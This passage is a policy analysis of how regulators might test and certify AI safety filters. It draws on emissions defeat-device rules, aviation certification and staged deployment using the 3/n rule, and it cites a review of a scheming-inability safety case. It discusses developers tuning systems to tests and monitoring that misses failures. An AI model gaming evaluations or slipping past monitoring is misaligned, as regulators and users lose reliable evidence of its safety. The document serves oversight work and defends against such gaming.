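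Evaluating a safety filter at additional error rates takes almost no extra work, because once the regulator has the filter's score for every test item, it can compute the share of harmful items caught at any false positive rate. Maintaining a supply of harmful items that developers haven't seen is more difficult, because each round of testing may reveal some of them. Secret tests are also harder for a rejected developer to challenge.

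The same rules set a "not-to-exceed" limit for a broad range of speeds and loads found in normal driving. A manufacturer can't meet it by improving only a few points in that range. But a single limit has to be loose enough for the hardest part of the range, and it soon needs many exceptions. The engine rules exclude engine starts, average emissions over at least 30 seconds, and let manufacturers ask for further exclusions.

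In 2005 the EPA began to require manufacturers to use portable equipment to measure emissions from engines in regular service. The eCFR's *Prohibition of defeat devices* also lets the regulator test an engine under any conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. Retesting after deployment is the hardest remedy to evade, because the manufacturer can't tune an engine to the test without tuning it to real driving.

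It is also the slowest, because the evidence arrives after people have used the system. For AI, someone has to read and grade real conversations, which costs money and intrudes on users' privacy. Unlike exhaust gas, many failures leave no obvious trace. The developer may also have replaced the model before the results come in.

A regulator could reasonably start by using a range of error rates and fresh test items, which together make tuning to the test much less rewarding. It could save retesting for widely used or dangerous systems.

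### Rates too low to test

The m/n formula often gives a limit that no laboratory can check before release. Under the 3/n rule, confirming a rate of 1 in 365 million takes about 1.1 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl apply aviation's one-in-a-billion limit to a car's automatic braking and want 99% confidence, which would take 4.6 billion trials without a failure if failures were counted directly.

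They propose a statistical shortcut that alters each test image slightly many times, fits a bell curve to the system's confidence scores, and estimates how often an alteration would cause an error. In one check, its estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That is impressive for a rate near 94%, but it is no evidence that the method is accurate at one in a billion. The final step uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, and would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples for a margin of one in a billion. Their limit is also per hour, while the test measures errors per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour.

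Aircraft regulators faced the same difficulty long ago. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million flights, while there might be only about 1,000 test flights before certification. The paper argues that a regulator initially needs only enough confidence to cover the first six months and the few aircraft in service by then, rather than the type's whole lifetime. Six months without a failure then justify flying a larger fleet for the next six.

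An AI developer could expand deployment in the same way. After r uses without a failure, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate at 3/r or less. If the regulator tolerates one expected incident per stage at the upper bound, the next stage can include up to r/3 uses.

| Stage | Failure-free uses so far | Size of next release |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| First release | 40,000 | 13,000 |
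| Second release | 53,000 | 18,000 |
| 33rd release | about 400 million | about 130 million |

At a million uses a day, the whole sequence takes a little over a year if nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is 1 in a million, a failure will probably occur within the first three million uses, and the regulator can stop the expansion after few incidents.

Staged release answers much of the objection, but it has limits. The aviation argument starts with some confidence, based on inspection of the design, that the software has no faults at all. This confidence justifies larger steps than test flights alone would. We can't have the same confidence in a language model, because it usually gives at least a tiny probability to harmful text.

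The operator also has to notice the failures. If monitoring catches only half of them, r uses with no detected failures give an upper bound of 6/r on the failure rate instead of 3/r, and the safe size of each stage halves.

Evidence from one setting may not carry over to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's failure-free driving in one setting should raise confidence in it in another. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence only from 84% to 90%, and more scenarios from the old setting would have added little. The most that the old evidence can raise confidence depends largely on what the assessor assumed at the start.

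Updates to the model cause the same problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that, without controls on changes and repeated tests, safety evidence for one version guarantees nothing about the next. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. A strict regulator would therefore send each new version back to the first stage, which would be slow, and developers who release models every few months would resist it. A compromise is to restart at a later stage if the new version matches the old one on the same tests, but those tests can't detect new failures rarer than they can measure.

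Staged deployment is not an acceptable way to find out whether a system will cause a catastrophe, however many stages it has. It suits harms that are frequent enough to appear early and mild enough that the first few are tolerable.

### Who should choose

The developer knows how the system performs at each operating point, and the deployer, such as a bank or hospital, knows the traffic and the base rate. But neither bears most of the harm when a chatbot helps someone commit a crime, so neither has a good claim to decide how much of that harm is tolerable.

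Levy and Perl think a public authority should set the acceptable failure rate before testing starts. They compare this rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society accepts in return for getting around. Koessler and colleagues also call regulators the most legitimate actors to set such limits, though they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

Companies have been slow to set risk tolerances themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 3% for setting a risk tolerance. The company already rated its models' risk from 1 to 5 but never stated which rating was too high.

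Regulators have weaknesses too. They know less about the systems than the developers do, they move slowly, and companies lobby them. Levy and Perl accept that an authority could define the test conditions badly and certify systems against the wrong measure. Public consultation can help with the value judgement but not the technical one. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels drawn from several affected groups, and Koessler and colleagues cite consultations by US nuclear regulators.

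Each party can supply what it knows. The authority sets m for each kind of harm after hearing from the public, the deployer reports the number of uses and the base rate, and the developer supplies the measured curve. The required error rate then follows by calculation, and an auditor can check each input separately.

The public also bears the false alarms, and the people a filter wrongly blocks may not be the people it protects. The authority also needs to set a limit on false alarms and check which groups bear them. If no system meets both limits, the authority has to decide whether to relax one of them or keep every system off the market.
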